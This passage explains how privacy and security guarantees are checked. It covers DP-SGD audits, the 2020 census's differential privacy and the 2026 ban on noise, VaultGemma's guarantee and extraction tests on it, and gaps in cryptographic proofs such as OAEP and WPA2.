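For the main test, Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 new models without the canary and 100,000 with it. They guessed that 174 models in the first group and 4,922 in the second had been trained with the canary. With 174 false positives, the claimed guarantee would allow about 216 true positives. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a probability of error below one in 10 billion.

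The attack detected the canary in only about 5 per cent of the models that had trained on it, but it refuted the claim because false positives were much rarer. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject ε = 0.21 with 99 per cent confidence.

The code calculated sensitivity incorrectly. It averaged the loss over a batch, which divided each example's signal by the batch size before clipping, so one example could still change the result by the full clipping limit. But the code also divided the sensitivity by the batch size, which made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096. The true ε may be far above 2.79, since an audit gives only a lower bound. The developers accepted the finding and increased the noise.

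Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier private-training programs with very similar mistakes. They also note that finding no leak with their canary would not have confirmed the guarantee, which has to hold for every possible record.

### Auditing with fewer training runs

By 2021, auditors could bring the lower bound for DP-SGD close to the proved ε, but only by training thousands of models on an artificial dataset that was empty except for the canary. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues achieved this with two training runs on ordinary datasets. They assumed that the auditor sees every noisy update, and they used the known shape of Gaussian noise. If measurements follow a bell curve, the auditor can estimate its centre and width from a modest number of them, then calculate how often extreme values occur without observing any.

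In 2024, Annamalai and De Cristofaro obtained nearly tight results for an auditor who sees only the final model and plants an ordinary input as the canary. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reviews these audits and says that lower bounds within about 30 per cent of the proved ε are achievable in many settings. The standard proof therefore does not greatly overstate what DP-SGD can leak. But Modi and colleagues caution that the audits relied on statistical shortcuts that are not always formally valid.

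Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) showed how to audit with a single training run. The auditor prepares thousands of canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, she guesses which ones were included. Each canary is its own small experiment, so the audit takes little more computation than the training.

One-run audits have a similar limit on the ε they can show. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the rate for randomised response. An auditor who gets all of 1,000 guesses right can again show only that ε is at least about 5.8. The canaries also all influence the same model, so one canary's effect can obscure another's. In 2025, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett studied how much audits based on such guesses can achieve without assumptions about the distribution of the scores.

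In practice, noise makes many of the guesses wrong. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives settings in which an absent canary's score has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.62, and a present canary's score has mean 4.10 and almost the same standard deviation. Guessing "present" for every score above the midpoint is right about 78 per cent of the time, which is possible even with an ε of 1.3. But the two bell curves correspond to an ε above 7 at δ = 10⁻⁵, because in the far tail one curve is more than a thousand times as high as the other. An auditor can guess only on canaries with extreme scores, but then she has fewer guesses to count.

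At each training step, Agrawal and colleagues measure how far the noisy gradient points in a canary's direction, and they add up these measurements to get the canary's score. They fit one bell curve to the scores of the absent canaries and another to those of the present ones, rather than converting the scores into guesses. They then report the smallest ε given by any pair of curves reasonably consistent with the data.

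Agrawal and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier with 5,000 canaries, which lowered its accuracy by about 1 percentage point. For a proved ε of 8, their lower bound was 6.65, compared with 3.33 from the method of Steinke and colleagues and 4.70 from a refinement by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri. Across the privacy levels they tried, their lower bounds were between 63 and 84 per cent of the proved value.

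They also introduced three deliberate errors into a program with a claimed ε of 8. An audit detects an error if its lower bound on ε is above 8.

| Version of the program | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
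| Twice as many training steps, same noise | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The Gaussian method detected all three errors, the refinement two and the original method none.

This extra power comes from assuming that the program's scores follow a bell curve. The measured scores did so closely except in the extreme tails, where there were few data points. The tails matter most at δ = 10⁻⁵, and 5,000 scores give little information about events with a probability of one in 100,000. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that the error from the bell-curve approximation is about a thousandth of δ, but this calculation assumes that the program correctly adds Gaussian noise at every step. The three errors changed the centre or width of the curves but not their shape. A program that trained normally but published its data once in a million runs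 would almost certainly pass.

The auditor also needs access to every noisy gradient, which an outside customer rarely has. The canaries are artificial gradients, each concentrated in a single parameter and with a length equal to the clipping limit, rather than records that a person could submit.

### When an audit finds almost nothing

Modi and colleagues designed a version of DP-SGD that leaks much less in audits but has the same proved ε. After each pass through the data, it scores every example by the largest entry in its gradient and permanently drops the highest-scoring ones, five from each class in most tests. Canaries tend to have unusually large gradients, so the filter usually removes them before the model learns much from them.

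The proof for DP-SGD still applies because an example's score depends only on that example and on a model the program has already trained privately. Suppose one dataset has examples with scores 9, 7, 4 and 2, and its neighbour lacks the first. Dropping the top example from each leaves 7, 4 and 2 in the first dataset and 4 and 2 in its neighbour, so they still differ by one example. The next training step therefore has the same privacy loss as before. The proof would not cover a filter that compared each gradient with the average of the others, because one person's data could then affect everyone's score.

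For each audit, Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with a canary and 200 without it, all with a proved ε of 10. The auditor could plant an input and inspect the final model. For one type of canary, the filter reduced the measured ε from 3.46 to 0 on MNIST and from 2.93 to 0 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Accuracy fell from 98.6 to 97.9 per cent on MNIST and from 71.0 to 70.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. For mislabelled digits, the filter reduced the measured ε only from 2.45 to 0.69. In a few other tests, the measured ε stayed the same or rose slightly.

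Modi and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for these results. One is that the filter does protect people. A model cannot memorise an unusual record that the filter removes early in training, so the true ε for someone who has only the final model may be far below 10. A failed attempt to design a canary that would evade the filter supports this explanation. Their program still dropped the canary, on average, within the first 17 of 100 passes, and the audit again measured 0.

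The filter may instead have disabled the test. Audits of this kind plant outliers, and the filter removes outliers, so a low result may mean only that nobody has yet found a canary that the filter fails to remove. The number of models also limits what the test can show. With 200 on each side, error counts alone could not have shown an ε above about 4.2, with or without the filter. Modi and colleagues went beyond counts by extrapolating from a Gaussian curve, which generally raises the measured value.

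The second reading is better for an attacker who sees every update and can insert gradients. The filter does nothing during the first pass, and it never removes a gradient that stays just below the cut-off. Modi and colleagues confirmed the weakness by inserting 500 identical gradients of that size. The audit measured the same large leak with and without the filter.

In another attack, the filter increased the leak. Modi and colleagues inserted 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, so the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the first group, leaving nothing to cancel the second, and the measured ε rose from 4.43 to 27.26. This figure is for the whole group of planted gradients, so it does not contradict the proved ε of 10 for a single record. The researchers could not reproduce the attack with ordinary images, and a company can prevent it by computing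 its own gradients and publishing only the final model.

The evidence does not settle which reading is right when an attacker can see only the final model. Modi and colleagues propose that designers try to reduce the audited ε as well as the proved one. They accept that the audited value will change as audits improve. But a developer who has proved ε = 10 and measured 0 in an audit can still promise users only ε = 10.

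### Giving the checker more access

An auditor can test a mechanism with fewer runs if the provider gives her more information, even if she doesn't trust it. Gilbert and McMillan consider a provider who supplies the full output distribution for every dataset. The auditor first calculates whether these distributions satisfy the definition, then tests whether the mechanism's actual outputs match them, and rejects the mechanism if either check fails. Comparing samples with a known distribution takes fewer runs than learning an unknown one, so for a positive δ the number of runs depends on √n instead of n, where n is the number of possible outputs. With a billion possible outputs, that factor falls from a billion to about 32,000, although the factor 1/α² remains.

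A description also makes pure differential privacy testable, as long as no output is too rare. Gilbert and McMillan's tester needs on the order of ln n/(α²β²) runs, where β is the smallest probability of any output. The test is practical for one person's randomised response, where β is 1/4, but infeasible for 30 people, where β is (1/4)³⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸. If the provider reveals only the mechanism's average output on each dataset, pure differential privacy generally remains untestable.

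With the source code, a checker can replay the program on a neighbouring dataset, as Re:cord-play does, or try to prove it private. But companies often treat their code and training data as secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way around this. They are cryptographic protocols that let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For private training, the statement would be that the company ran a specified version of DP-SGD on a particular dataset and obtained a particular model. One way to arrange this is as follows:

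1. The company publishes a commitment to its training data, a short string that fixes the data without revealing it.
2. The company commits to some random bits, and the auditor then sends random bits of her own. The company combines the two to choose its batches and generate its noise.
3. The company trains the model and produces a proof that every batch, clipped gradient and noisy sum followed from the committed data and the combined bits.
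4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the data or the noise.

The second step is necessary because a company that chose its own random bits could pick ones that produce almost no noise and still follow the algorithm exactly. The auditor must not learn the combined bits, or she could subtract the noise.

Such a proof could rule out some failures that sampling easily misses. For example, if the statement being proved specifies Poisson sampling, a company could not shuffle its data instead and still report the ε for Poisson sampling. The main drawback is that proving a calculation was correct takes far more computation than doing it, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

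The proof would establish only that the company ran the stated algorithm. If that algorithm were one of the faulty versions of the sparse vector technique, the output would still leak private information even though the company could prove it had run the algorithm correctly. The proof also would not show that each person contributed only one record, or that the company had not trained a second model on the same data and added to everyone's privacy loss. The auditor would also have to trust the cryptography, because in most practical systems a company could forge a proof if it could solve certain mathematical problems that researchers believe are intractable.

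## Differential privacy in the census and in a language model

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to publish results of the 2020 census, and Google used it to train VaultGemma, a language model it released in September 2025. Both published the parameters of their privacy guarantees, which rest on proofs. But the guarantees protect very different units, and outsiders can check only part of what each organisation claims.

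### Why the Census Bureau changed its method

Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. From 1990 to 2010, it relied on swapping, which exchanges some records between areas before the Bureau produces its tables. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Bureau had to keep the details of swapping secret because publishing them would have weakened the protection. Researchers therefore could not calculate how much swapping had distorted a table.

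Swapping also protected people less well than the Bureau had assumed. Every published table limits what the records behind it can be. Suppose a block has three residents, and the tables show one child, one Asian resident and no Asian adults. The child must be Asian, although no table gives the child's race. Modern software can make such deductions on a very large scale, and commercial databases can then supply the names. *Census TopDown* (2022) describes an internal study in which Bureau staff reconstructed the 2010 responses of tens of millions of people and correctly identified them. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the Bureau decided in 2017 that its earlier methods would not be enough for 2020.

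### How the Bureau added noise

The first 2020 census product to use the new method was the redistricting file, which states use to draw voting districts. It divides the country into about 5.9 million blocks where people live or could live, and sorts the people in each into 2,016 categories: 8 types of living quarters, 2 age groups, 2 ethnicities and 63 combinations of races. That makes 11.9 billion counts, or about 36 for every US resident, so most of them are zero.

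The Bureau's program, the TopDown Algorithm, works as follows:

1. Count people in various categories at six geographic levels (country, state, county, tract, block group and block), and add whole-number Gaussian noise to each count.
2. For the whole country, find the set of non-negative numbers that best fits the noisy counts, giving the least noisy ones the most weight. Then round them to whole numbers.
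3. Do the same for the states, with the extra condition that their counts add up to the national ones. Continue down to the blocks.
4. Write a list of artificial records that matches the final counts, and produce the published tables from it.

The fourth step makes the tables consistent, so a figure that appears in two tables is the same in both. Each person contributes to the counts at all six levels, so the privacy losses from the levels add up. The later steps post-process the noisy counts, but they also use a few exact figures that the Bureau supplies.

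Measuring each geographic level separately makes the totals for large areas much more accurate. If the Bureau added noise only to block totals, with a standard deviation of 5 people, the error in the total for a county of 3,000 blocks would have a standard deviation of about 270 people. In a test version from April 2021, the Bureau gave county totals about 2.5 per cent of the privacy loss it allowed for data on persons. By the theorem that Abowd and colleagues use, this share corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 6 people, whatever the size of the county.

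### Counts without noise

The Bureau published three kinds of count exactly: the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico; the number of housing units in each block; and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and nursing homes, in each block. It left the state totals exact because they determine each state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. It treated the other two as public information because it already shares address counts with local governments.

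These exact counts fall outside the guarantee. If two neighbouring datasets place one person in different states, their state totals always differ, so no finite ε can cover publishing them. Abowd and colleagues state that their privacy accounting leaves out these counts. In practice, a state's exact population reveals very little about anyone, but the proof covers only the noisy counts, not the whole release. *Census TopDown*, an outside study, calls the algorithm's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood".

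### The parameters of the census guarantee

The protected unit is one person's record, or one housing unit's record in the housing tables. Neighbouring datasets differ only in the contents of one record. The Bureau measured total privacy loss with ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, and set ρ to 2.63 for the redistricting file.

A value of ρ corresponds to a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. The conversion that Abowd and colleagues use is

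ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For ρ = 2.63, this gives an ε of about 18.2 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and about 14.7 at δ = 10⁻⁶. At an ε of 18.2, changing one person's record could make some output about 80 million times as likely.

Bureau researchers object to judging the release by that one number. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022), they compare what an attacker could infer about a person from the actual tables with what the attacker could infer if the Bureau had replaced that person's record with a fixed one. The difference depends on what the attacker wants to know.

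Suppose he knows everything in her record except which block in a small group she lives in. Only the block-level counts can help him, because moving her within the group doesn't change any higher-level count. In the April 2021 test version, block-level counts accounted for about half of the ρ for persons. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the ε for this question was about 7.5, compared with 10.9 for her whole record. That is an improvement, but an ε of 7.5 still allows a factor of about 1,800.

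### Who can check the census guarantee

The Bureau publicly released the production code, technical documents and test products, as *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) notes. It could do this because differential privacy requires only the random numbers to stay secret, not the method. The program draws its noise with an exact whole-number sampler, which avoids the floating-point leak that Mironov found.

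Anyone can therefore check the algorithm's proof and look for errors in the code. But the code specific to the 2020 census is 78,428 lines long, and Abowd and colleagues describe 11,513 lines of automated tests for it rather than a machine-checked proof. Outsiders also cannot run the code on the confidential records to confirm that the Bureau published its output.

One step in the process did not strictly meet the standards of formal privacy, as Abowd and colleagues acknowledge. Before publication, staff compared the output with the confidential data to look for errors that seemed unacceptable. They found none, but if they had found one and changed the release, the change would have depended on data without noise.

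### The dispute over accuracy

Early tests alarmed many people who use census data, and Republican officials in Alabama sued to stop the new method. Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the case was dropped and that states across the country drew their voting districts with the noisy data.

Part of the concern was justified. The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, but the published tables cannot contain negative counts. If the Bureau added noise with a standard deviation of 5 to counts that were all zero, then replaced every negative result with zero, the counts would rise by 2 people on average. Because the totals for larger areas are already fixed, the extra people must be subtracted from other counts, usually those of larger groups. The TopDown Algorithm reduces this bias by settling the large totals first,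 but it cannot eliminate the bias.

Abowd and colleagues reply that the bias comes from requiring realistic-looking records, not from differential privacy. They add that swapping and suppression also distorted earlier censuses, by amounts that users could not calculate. The Bureau's target for the redistricting file, set using 2010 data, was that in places with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population should be within 5 percentage points of the census figure at least 95 per cent of the time. The Bureau could not tune the program on the 2020 data, because the settings would then have leaked information about it.

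The Bureau also responded by adding less noise, raising ρ from 0.1885 in a November 2020 test version to 1.095 in April 2021 and 2.63 in the final release. If the Bureau had kept dividing ρ among the counts in the same way, the full increase would have cut the noise to about a quarter of its November level. The final figures work much better for voting districts than for single blocks. For example, Abowd and colleagues warn that dividing the household population by the number of occupied homes gives unreliable results in sparsely populated areas.

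In October 2025, Senator Jim Banks wrongly claimed that the census's use of differential privacy had given Democrats extra seats in Congress. The state totals used to allocate seats contained no noise. Steven Ruggles, a population researcher at the University of Minnesota, told Talking Points Memo (*How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*) that neither differential privacy nor swapping could have affected the allocation.

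### The 2026 ban on noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, forbids the Bureau from adding noise to any new statistical product. The Bureau must instead use "coarsening", which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding figures or using wider age groups. As a last resort, it may withhold figures.

The order rules out every form of differential privacy, including the 2020 version. Without randomness, two neighbouring datasets produce either the same table or different tables that distinguish them with certainty. The definition doesn't allow the second case for any finite ε and any δ below 1, so a method without noise could satisfy the definition only if its output didn't depend on anyone's data.

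The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) notes that the order gave no reason for the change, but that Bureau officials have publicly said noise erodes trust because the techniques are hard to explain. This is a fair point about communication, but the permitted methods also have weaknesses. If a table shows a total of 10, one published count of 6 and two withheld counts, anyone who knows one of the withheld counts can work out the other. Abowd and colleagues point out that such information may become public years after the table is published.

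The Census Bureau says in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) that the order does not affect the 2020 data already published. It plans to release a demonstration product for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish changing its methods for the annual American Community Survey by 2029. It accepts that the permitted methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups. John Abowd, who led the 2020 change as the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that the Bureau would have to redesign the 2030 redistricting data completely, and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. A future administration could revoke the order before then.

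### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained from the start with DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words and word fragments), or perhaps 700 to 800 English words.

Training took 100,000 steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit, so in a single step it was smaller than the largest contribution one sequence could make. Much of the protection came from random sampling. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch.

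Google's privacy proof covers the sampling method it used in training, unlike the proofs for many earlier uses of DP-SGD. The training program used a form of Poisson sampling that pads or cuts batches to a fixed size, and the privacy accounting includes the effect of these changes. Google also used zero-out adjacency, in which a blank record replaces the protected one. Outsiders have the finished model and the main training settings, but not the training data, so they cannot confirm that the training run followed the description.

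Meeting the privacy guarantee made VaultGemma much less capable. Sinha and colleagues compare it with Gemma 3, a similar-sized Google model trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
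| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues sampled about a million passages from the training data. They gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed small differences. The same test detected some memorisation in every Gemma model that Google had trained without differential privacy.

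### When text appears more than once

Google's guarantee treats two copies of the same sequence as two separate units, and the training data contained many repeats. Google drew more heavily on better sources, so a single document could enter the data up to seven times. Different websites may also carry the same text. A long document fills several sequences, which also count as separate units.

To find the guarantee for text that appears in ten sequences, we can remove the copies one at a time. Each removal changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e², plus δ. After two removals, the bound is

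e²(e²p + δ) + δ = e⁴p + (1 + e²)δ,

where p is the probability of the result without either copy. After ten, the factor is e²⁰, about 485 million, and the slack has grown to about 0.008. If a model without the text had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it, the guarantee would allow a chance of about 49 per cent with ten copies. With only one copy, it would allow about 7 in a billion.

With 13 copies, the slack exceeds 1, so this bound rules nothing out. A direct analysis of the training run might prove a smaller privacy loss for repeated text, but the published values of ε and δ are not enough to prove it.

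The published guarantee therefore does not protect a person whose name and telephone number appear on 13 web pages. Google could have protected a larger unit, such as everything one person wrote, but that would have required more noise for the same ε, and web pages often do not identify their authors.

### Extracting text from VaultGemma

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) tested VaultGemma on text that was likely to be repeated. They used passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. The first 50 tokens of each passage had only one continuation in the Pile, and the researchers excluded continuations that merely repeated themselves or copied the opening.

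VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 7.6 per cent of the 14,460 passages. The rate was 10.7 per cent for Llama 3.2, a model of similar size from Meta, and 10.9 per cent for a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. With five attempts at each passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 per cent. Differential privacy may explain VaultGemma's lower rates, but VaultGemma is also a less capable model.

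Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not contradict the guarantee, because it covers only single sequences. The results are also consistent with Google's own test, which sampled passages uniformly and so included mostly text that appears once. Models rarely memorise such text even without differential privacy, so the test was not demanding.

However, some of the results could contradict the guarantee if Google checked them against its data. For example, VaultGemma completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 apparently random characters. A model that had never seen the hash would have about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of guessing the last 20. If the hash had appeared in only five training sequences, the guarantee would limit the chance of this result to about 4 in 10 million. The result would then be strong evidence that something had gone wrong in the training or the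 proof.

The hash may well have appeared far more often. If the source data held five copies and Google sampled each one seven times, the hash would appear 35 times in training, and the guarantee rules out nothing at that number. Diwan and colleagues did not have the training data, so they could not count the copies or confirm that the passages were in it.

They also gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts, such as "Email address of Alice is", and two of the answers contained correct details about real people. They say this is not evidence of memorisation, again because they could not check the training data.

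### What a given ε means

Many critics regard a guarantee with a large ε as empty. At the census value of 18.2, an attacker who starts with a one-in-a-million suspicion about someone could end up almost 99 per cent sure, and the guarantee would still hold. Apple's first use of differential privacy drew the same criticism. The company advertised an ε of 1, but its system allowed 16 per person per day, which adds up to 160 after ten days.

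Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that choosing ε is hard because privacy risk is hard to estimate by any method. The harm from a disclosure depends on who receives the information and what else they know, and no single number can capture that. An organisation that removes names or blurs ages faces the same uncertainty, but without an ε it is easier to overlook. Cyffers therefore wants anyone who proposes an alternative to differential privacy to justify it, instead of leaving privacy researchers to break each new method.

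Cyffers also argues that a large ε can be less alarming than it looks when there are many possible answers. The two-coin survey gives the true answer 75 per cent of the time and has an ε of 1.10. If respondents choose among 3,790 emoji instead of yes and no, a version that gives the true answer equally often has an ε of about 9.3.

This example is less reassuring than Cyffers suggests. An onlooker who thought yes and no equally likely goes from 50 to 75 per cent confidence after hearing the answer. One who thought every emoji equally likely goes from 0.03 to 75 per cent. The larger ε correctly reflects how much more the second onlooker has learned.

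Cyffers's main argument is a good reason not to replace differential privacy with a method that has no guarantee, but it does not make a guarantee at ε = 18 strong. The actual leak may be much smaller than the proof allows, and Cyffers cites research on known attacks as evidence. But Cyffers also criticises other methods for relying on known attacks, since future attacks may be better. Differential privacy has the same problem at a large ε, although it still lets organisations add up the losses from several releases.

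Cyffers is more convincing in warning against comparing values of ε without checking what each one covers. Suppose 10,000 people send noisy updates to a server that combines them. The same noise might give an ε of 100 against the server, which sees each person's update, and an ε of about 1 against people who see only the combined result. A company can report the smaller number without giving anyone more protection.

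The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar view in its 2025 guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees. It tells evaluators to consider ε together with the unit of privacy, the trust that people must place in whoever holds the data, and the correctness of the software. VaultGemma's ε of 2 is a far stronger guarantee than the census's 18.2 by that number alone, but the two figures apply to different units. The census figure covers everything the redistricting file's noisy counts could reveal about a person's record, while VaultGemma's covers one passage of a few hundred words. For someone whose personal details appear in ten such passages, the proved ε is 20.

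## Cryptographic security proved from hardness assumptions

Cryptographers have used formal definitions of secrecy since the early 1980s, and web browsers, phones and banks now depend on encryption schemes with published security proofs. But nobody has proved any of these schemes secure without relying on an unproven assumption. A scheme with a short key is secure only if no program can break it in a reasonable time, including programs not yet invented, and testing cannot rule out every possible attack. An unconditional proof would also settle whether P = NP, a question that has been open for more than fifty years.

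Cryptographers therefore prove the weaker claim that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a particular mathematical problem. They choose a problem that many capable people have tried and failed to solve efficiently.

### Semantic security as a guessing game

Goldwasser and Micali introduced the standard definition of secrecy in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). An encryption scheme is semantically secure if an attacker with realistic computing power learns essentially nothing about a message from its encrypted form, whatever she knew beforehand. This resembles Dalenius's goal for databases, which Dwork proved impossible. Encryption can achieve it because only the recipient has the key, whereas a statistical table must be informative to the same public that must not learn individual records from it.

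Cryptographers usually state the definition as a game between an attacker and a challenger:

1. The challenger generates a secret key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, such as "sell" and "hold".
3. The challenger flips a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

The attacker's advantage is |Pr[she is right] − 1/2|, so an attacker who is right 60 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.1. The scheme is secure if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible advantage. The game covers all partial information. If an attacker could tell from the encrypted text whether a message begins with a vowel, she could choose one message that does and one that doesn't, and win.

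In the public-key version, the attacker also has the encryption key. She can beat any scheme that always encrypts a message the same way, because she can encrypt both messages herself and compare the results with the ciphertext she was given. Secure public-key encryption therefore has to be randomized.

Differential privacy also compares two cases, but unlike semantic security with a short key, its bound holds against attackers with unlimited computing time. An attacker could find a 128-bit key by trying all 2^128 values, although this would take about 10^22 years at a billion keys a second.

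### A reduction, step by step

A pseudorandom generator G stretches a short random seed of, say, 128 bits into a string of a million bits that looks random. The sender and recipient share a seed k, and the sender encrypts a message m as m ⊕ G(k), which flips the bits of m where G(k) has a 1. The recipient flips the same bits back.

The assumption is that no efficient program can tell G(k), for a random k, from a million truly random bits. To prove the encryption secure, we show that an attacker who wins the guessing game would give us such a program. The program receives a string z, which is either G(k) or random, and works as follows:

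1. Run the attacker and let her choose two messages, m₀ and m₁.
2. Flip a coin to choose b, which is 0 or 1, and give her m_b ⊕ z.
3. Answer "generator" if she guesses b correctly and "random" if she does not.

If z is random, then every bit of m_b ⊕ z is a fair coin flip, whichever message the program chose, so the attacker is right exactly half the time. If z is G(k), she is playing the real game and is right with probability 1/2 + a, where a is her advantage. (If she is usually wrong, the program swaps its answers.) With a = 0.1, the program answers "generator" for 60 per cent of the generator's strings and 50 per cent of random ones. A few hundred trials would be enough to detect that difference.

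This argument, called a reduction, uses only the attacker's inputs and outputs, so it applies even to attacks that nobody has invented. The program takes only slightly longer than the attacker and distinguishes the strings with the same advantage. An attacker therefore can't win the game if nobody can distinguish the strings for G that well in that time.

The game allows only one message per seed. If the sender encrypts two messages with the same G(k), an eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel G(k), which leaves m ⊕ m′. If she knows one message, she can then compute the other.

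### What the assumptions are worth

Reductions let cryptographers focus their scrutiny on a few public assumptions that many schemes depend on. One is the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which people have attacked intensively since the invention of RSA encryption in 1977. Without reductions, every new scheme would need its own decades of attempted attacks.

These assumptions remain unproved, and some have failed. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently, which is why companies are now switching to post-quantum schemes. Newer assumptions carry more risk. In 2022 an attack broke SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that had reached a late stage of the US standards competition, in about an hour on one processor core.

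### The gap in the OAEP proof

A reduction can also be wrong. OAEP, which Bellare and Rogaway introduced in 1994, randomises a message before applying a function f, such as RSA, that only the holder of the private key can reverse. The sender picks a random string r and computes

s = (m followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r), t = r ⊕ H(s), ciphertext = f(s, t).

The proof treats the hash functions G and H as perfectly random. On decryption, the recipient rejects any message that lacks the zeros.

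Bellare and Rogaway's proof was meant to cover chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the attacker can have any ciphertext decrypted except the one she is trying to break. They reasoned that she could not produce a valid ciphertext without already knowing its message, so she would learn nothing new from the decryptions. But Shoup (2000) found in *OAEP Reconsidered* that this argument does not account for ciphertexts made by altering the target ciphertext.

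Suppose f leaves s readable and hides t, but lets anyone flip chosen bits of the hidden t. The attacker flips some message bits in s, then flips bits of t to compensate for the change in H(s). The recipient recovers the same r, finds the zeros intact and gets the original message with the chosen bits flipped. The attacker asks for this decryption and flips the bits back to recover the message. Yet f may be hard to reverse, which was all the proof had assumed. Shoup proved that no standard reduction could derive the scheme's security from that assumption for every such f.

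Defenders of the method point out that other cryptographers proved RSA-OAEP secure the same year, using a property of RSA that other functions may lack. ETSI's copy of the widely used OpenSSL library contains a comment that directs readers to the new proof. Still, experts had trusted a short, famous and invalid argument for six years. In 2011 Barthe and colleagues used a computer to check a proof of OAEP's security.

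### How much a loose reduction guarantees

Koblitz and Menezes (2004) argue in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often misleads. One of their best-known complaints is about loose reductions, which turn a fast attack on a scheme into a much slower solution of the underlying problem.

RSA full-domain hash is a signature scheme in which the signer hashes a message and applies the private RSA operation to the result. In the original proof, the reduction embeds an RSA problem in one of the hash values the forger requests, and it succeeds if the forger then forges a signature on that message. If the forger requests q hashes, this happens about once in q attempts. A forger that needs T steps therefore yields a method of solving RSA in about qT steps.

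Experts estimate that breaking 2,048-bit RSA takes about 2^112 steps, or 10^17 years on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. A forger might compute nearly one hash per step, so q could be close to T. The proof then guarantees only that T² is at least 2^112, so T is at least 2^56. That many steps would take a little over two years on the same computer, or less than a day on a thousand of them. To get a guarantee of 2^112 steps from this proof, the signer would need a key of more than 7,680 bits.

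Defenders reply that nobody knows how to forge these signatures faster than by breaking RSA, so the gap may be a weakness of the proof rather than the scheme. Jean-Sébastien Coron reduced the proof's loss to a factor of roughly the number of signatures issued, which the signer can limit, and Katz and Wang found that hashing one extra bit with each message reduces it to about 2. In a 2006 essay, Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, rejected the whole critique as philosophically mistaken.

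Koblitz and Menezes's numbers are correct, so a company that uses 2,048-bit keys with the original proof cannot claim a proved security level of 2^112. But their example does not count against reductions in general, because the reduction for the pseudorandom generator loses no security.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the encryption of WPA2, the main Wi-Fi security standard, even though its handshake had a published security proof. In the handshake, a phone and a router exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. The phone starts using the key after the third message and replies with the fourth. If the fourth gets lost, the router sends the third again. Many phones then reinstalled the same key and reset their packet counter.

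WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a string generated from the key and the packet number. After the reset, the phone reused earlier strings, which broke the one-message rule in the generator proof. An attacker could cause this just by blocking the fourth message. Worse, some Android phones installed an all-zero key.

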